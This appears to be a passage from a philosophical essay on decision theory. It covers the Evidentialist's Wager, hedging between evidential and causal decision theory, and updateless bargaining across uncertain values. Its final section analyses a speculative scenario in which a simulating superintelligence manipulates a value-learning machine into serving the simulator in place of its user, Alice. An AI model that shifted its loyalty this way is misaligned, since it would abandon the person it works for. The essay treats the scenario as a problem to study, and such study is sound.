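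One difference is that comparing stakes under different theories requires a common unit, while counting observers needs no exchange rate. *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (Côté 2023) raises the more basic objection that average choice-worthiness across theories is undefined under reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory.

A thirder who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) in the Sleeping Beauty problem applies the same multiplier twice. The woman with the coupon would make the same mistake if she used SIA and then added up the copies' gains. Her price under an even mixture of total and average utilitarianism would rise from 0.60 to 0.75, which is more than either attitude would justify in advance.

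### The Evidentialist's Wager

The number of similar agents can also multiply the stakes for someone who is unsure which decision theory is right. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist who is undecided between EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) should usually act on EDT, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely.

The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem, again with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds either ten doses or nothing. On the evidential calculation, taking only box B saves 9.9 lives on average and taking both saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. On the causal calculation, taking both saves one more life than taking only box B. If the agent's credence in EDT is 1 per cent, taking only box B has an expected gain of 0.01·8.8 = 0.088 lives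 and an expected loss of 0.99, so she should take both.

Now suppose that n other people face the same choice elsewhere or in the future, and that her taking one box is evidence that each of them is 1 percentage point more likely to do so. Under EDT, each person adds 0.01·8.8 = 0.088 lives to the difference. Under CDT they add nothing, because her choice has no effect on them. Taking one box is now better when

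0.01·(8.8 + 0.088n) > 0.99,

which holds if n is above 1,025. If the others were exact copies of her, eleven would be enough.

MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative. They cite Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. If one in a million of those people faced such a choice, with the same weak correlation, a credence in EDT of about one in a billion would be enough to favor the option EDT recommends.

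The argument requires an altruistic agent, one who cares about lives that other people save. Doubt about whether she cares weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. If she has credence q that those lives matter as much as the ones she saves herself, n must be above 1,025/q. If q is 1 per cent, n must be above 102,500 people.

### Why hedge, and on what scale

The Wager assumes that doubts about decision theory should affect what a person does. To support this, MacAskill and colleagues describe a choice between taking only box B, which may hold $1 million, and also taking box A, which is empty. Under CDT, the two options are equally good. Under EDT, taking only B is better by $980,000 on average, so even someone with 90 per cent credence in CDT should surely leave A. If A instead holds $980,000, the options are equally good under EDT and taking both boxes is better under CDT, so someone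 with 90 per cent credence in EDT should take both. Neither theory alone requires leaving A in the first case and taking it in the second.

MacAskill and colleagues also ran a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes under EDT were higher. This suggests that people hedge in such cases, but it doesn't suggest that they should.

The problem of scale is easier here than with moral theories. An agent maximises expected value under both EDT and CDT, and the theories differ only in which probabilities they use. EDT uses the probability of an outcome given that she performs the act, and CDT uses the probability that the outcome would occur if she performed it. A life saved can therefore count the same under both theories.

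A critic might object that this scale favours EDT from the start, just as making total and average utilitarianism agree about a one-person world favours the total view. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale can also favour CDT. In their example, box A holds $10,000, box B may hold $20,000, and the agent will give her winnings to charity. Her evil twin, who always makes the same choice, faces boxes with half as much money and will spend his winnings on undoing the charity's work. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by $10,000. Under EDT, taking one box is better by only $4,800, because the twin's matching choice cancels half of the $9,600 advantage it would otherwise have.

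### Replies to the Wager

The evidence about other people's choices would cancel out if evil twins were as common as good ones, or if people who tend to take two boxes when she takes one were as common as people who tend to choose as she does. MacAskill and colleagues answer that an exact balance among so many people would be a striking coincidence. If the unhelpful people were in the majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and the stakes would still be higher under EDT.

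However, she doesn't know the actual balance, so her decision depends on the balance she expects. If she thinks a surplus of a billion good twins is as likely as a surplus of a billion evil twins, the expected surplus is zero, even though one side is certain to be larger. A small tilt in her credences toward good twins restores the Wager, since odds of 51 to 49 give an expected surplus of 20 million good twins. She has some reason for such a tilt, because she is one example of an agent with her values, and most evolved creatures probably agree that suffering is bad. But this is a guess about minds nobody has met, and the Wager depends heavily on it.

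Conitzer's Dutch book with the white and black rooms is a reason to have less credence in EDT. His two women share a bank account and want exactly the same thing, so conflicting goals, the usual explanation when rational agents reach an outcome they all dislike, can't explain their result. Conitzer suggests that a follower of EDT might restrict the theory to cases where her choice is not evidence about similar decisions, although he isn't sure that this would be coherent. The restriction would also exclude the correlations that the Wager depends on.

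But lowering one's credence in EDT may not defeat the Wager if a credence of one in a billion is enough for it to work. MacAskill and colleagues add that the Wager works equally well for functional decision theory (FDT), so refuting EDT would not defeat it. Someone who rejects fanaticism about moral theories will probably see this as a reason to distrust the argument.

MacAskill and colleagues also admit that they have no solution to the regress of doubts. An agent should have some credence in the view that she should simply follow her favourite decision theory, and that view rules out hedging. It is also unclear what "ought" means in the claim that we ought to hedge. With moral doubt, we can distinguish what morality requires from what it is rational to do given one's doubts, but EDT and CDT are already theories of what is rational. They therefore defend only the conditional conclusion that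 if we ought to hedge, we should generally follow EDT.

If the universe is infinite, as several leading cosmological theories imply, there are infinitely many agents like her, and either choice is evidence that they save infinitely many lives. She can still compare the choices by looking at larger and larger regions centred on her and preferring the act with the higher expected value in every region above a certain size. As the regions grow, the stakes under EDT increase without limit while those under CDT stay the same, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough to favour the act EDT recommends.

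The problem with this rule is that its rankings depend on where people are. A ranking can reverse if the people saved by agents who choose the opposite way are moved closer to her, even when no one's welfare changes. A rule that ignores location avoids this, but many infinite worlds then can't be ranked, given some other plausible assumptions.

### Choosing a policy before learning one's values

An updateless agent judges policies by her original credences. If she expects to find out what she values, in simple cases it makes no difference whether she chooses a policy before or after she does. Suppose that on Sunday, Beauty has equal credence in total and average utilitarianism, and that at every awakening she will read a letter that tells her which is hers. The coupon costs 60p. Always buying is worth ½·0.1 − ½·0.1 = 0, and never buying is also worth 0. The best policy is to buy only if she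 is a total utilitarian, which is worth 0.05. She would do the same if she decided after reading the letter. The exchange rate no longer affects her choice, because each attitude applies only to the cases in which it is hers.

She could also be updateless in a stricter way, by adopting the average of the two attitudes on Sunday and never revising it, whatever the letter says. She would then gain nothing by rigging what she learns about her values, or by learning about them at all. This rule might suit somebody who expects her values to change and wants to protect the ones she has, but it is a poor rule for somebody trying to discover what she has valued all along.

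Choosing the policy first does matter when her actions under one set of values affect what happens under another. In a variant of counterfactual mugging, for example, a fair coin could decide whether she will turn out to value art or wildlife. If she values art, Omega asks her to give up one unit of it. If she values wildlife, Omega protects ten units of it, but only if it predicts that she would have given up the art had she valued art. She learns that she values art. By her original credences, she should give up the unit if ten units of wildlife count for more than one unit of art, so she again needs an exchange rate between the two. The original mugging didn't require one because both sums were in dollars and she had only one utility function.

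Other arrangements need no exchange rate. Suppose one of two copies will learn that she values art and the other that she values wildlife. Each can produce one unit of what she values or three units of what the other values. If their policy is to work for each other, there will be three units of art and three of wildlife instead of one of each. This is better by both standards, however we scale them, although the copy who cares only about art will spend her time protecting wildlife. An agent's obligation to values she turns out not to have seems strongest in cases like this, where an agent with either set of values would have agreed to the policy beforehand. The obligation seems weaker when the agreement depends on an exchange rate, because she can reasonably ask who chose the rate.

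Dai (2014) applies this kind of bargain to moral uncertainty in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, using Bostrom and Ord's parliament of theories. Astronomical waste is the value lost when resources that could support enormous numbers of good lives go unused. Total utilitarians care much more about this waste in a universe with room for more lives, so their delegates in the parliament would trade votes in small universes for votes in large ones.

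For example, suppose a small and a large universe are equally likely, and all delegates assign control of the small one a value of 1. The total utilitarian delegates value control of the large one at 1,000, and the other delegates value it at 1. If each side has half the influence in both universes, the total utilitarians expect 250.25 and the others 0.5. If the total utilitarians trade their influence in the small universe for 60 per cent of the influence in the large one, they expect 300 and the others 0.7. A person who finds herself in the small universe would then give less weight to astronomical waste.

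No delegates ever made this trade. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai describes the reasoning as behaving as if a deal had been made because one should have made it, and accepts that this may not persuade a total utilitarian. An agent who updates on the size of her universe has no reason to be persuaded, because all the benefits are in universes she now knows she isn't in.

### Values that are only partly defined

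These bargains require each set of values to assign a number to every outcome. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Dai doubts that human values can do this. When he considers outcomes involving extremely large numbers of people, his own apparent utility function seems to return "I don't know", and he asks how to calculate an expected utility that includes that answer. People may also give essentially random answers in these cases. The philosopher betting on a trillion trillion copies needs a definite number in this kind of case, where his intuitions are least reliable.

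Dai's other problem is how to carry values over to a new decision theory. People act partly from habit and social role. Someone who thinks of herself as an environmentalist may do whatever she thinks environmentalists do, without estimating the consequences. If she adopts updateless decision theory (UDT), she has to decide which of the values in that role belong in her new utility function. A reply to the post suggests comparing the old and new theories across many scenarios and switching only if the gain in simplicity outweighs the losses. But the old theory helps determine what counts as a loss, so this test could block a correction she needs.

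This problem limits the Wager. MacAskill and colleagues can give EDT and CDT the same value function because an altruist wants the same things whichever theory is right. But a selfish person who adopts UDT may have to change her values too, because UDT cannot accommodate preferences about which copy she is. The stakes under the two theories then have no obvious common scale.

### Simulated learners

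Ignorance of both kinds could also make a machine easier to manipulate. People discussing AI alignment online have imagined a distant superintelligence that runs many simulations of a machine to influence the real one. The scenario is speculative, since it requires a simulator with the motive and resources to do this and a machine that takes the possibility seriously.

Suppose the machine thinks there are 99 simulated copies of it for every real one, and it can't tell which it is. This hardly matters if it already knows that its objective is to help Alice. If it is 99 per cent sure that it is simulated, an act worth 10 to the real Alice and nothing in a simulation has an expected value of 0.1, but that act is still the best thing to do.

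A machine that is still learning its objective can't rely on this argument. The simulator can replace Alice with a figure that looks and behaves like a person but represents the simulator's own aims. If the machine's objective is to satisfy whoever is in front of it, it will have credence 0.99 that it ought to serve the simulator. The simulator could raise that credence by running more copies, and could also try to make its aims look more important than Alice's.

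One reply is that the simulator can tamper only with what the simulated copies see. If the real machine acts as if it is outside any simulation, it will learn from the real Alice, and the simulated copies' mistakes won't affect her. Turning this into a precise instruction would require a formal way to pick out the hypotheses in which the machine is in a simulation, and nobody has an obvious way to write one. A machine that is unsure of its values also can't rule out at the start that the simulators are the ones it is supposed to serve.
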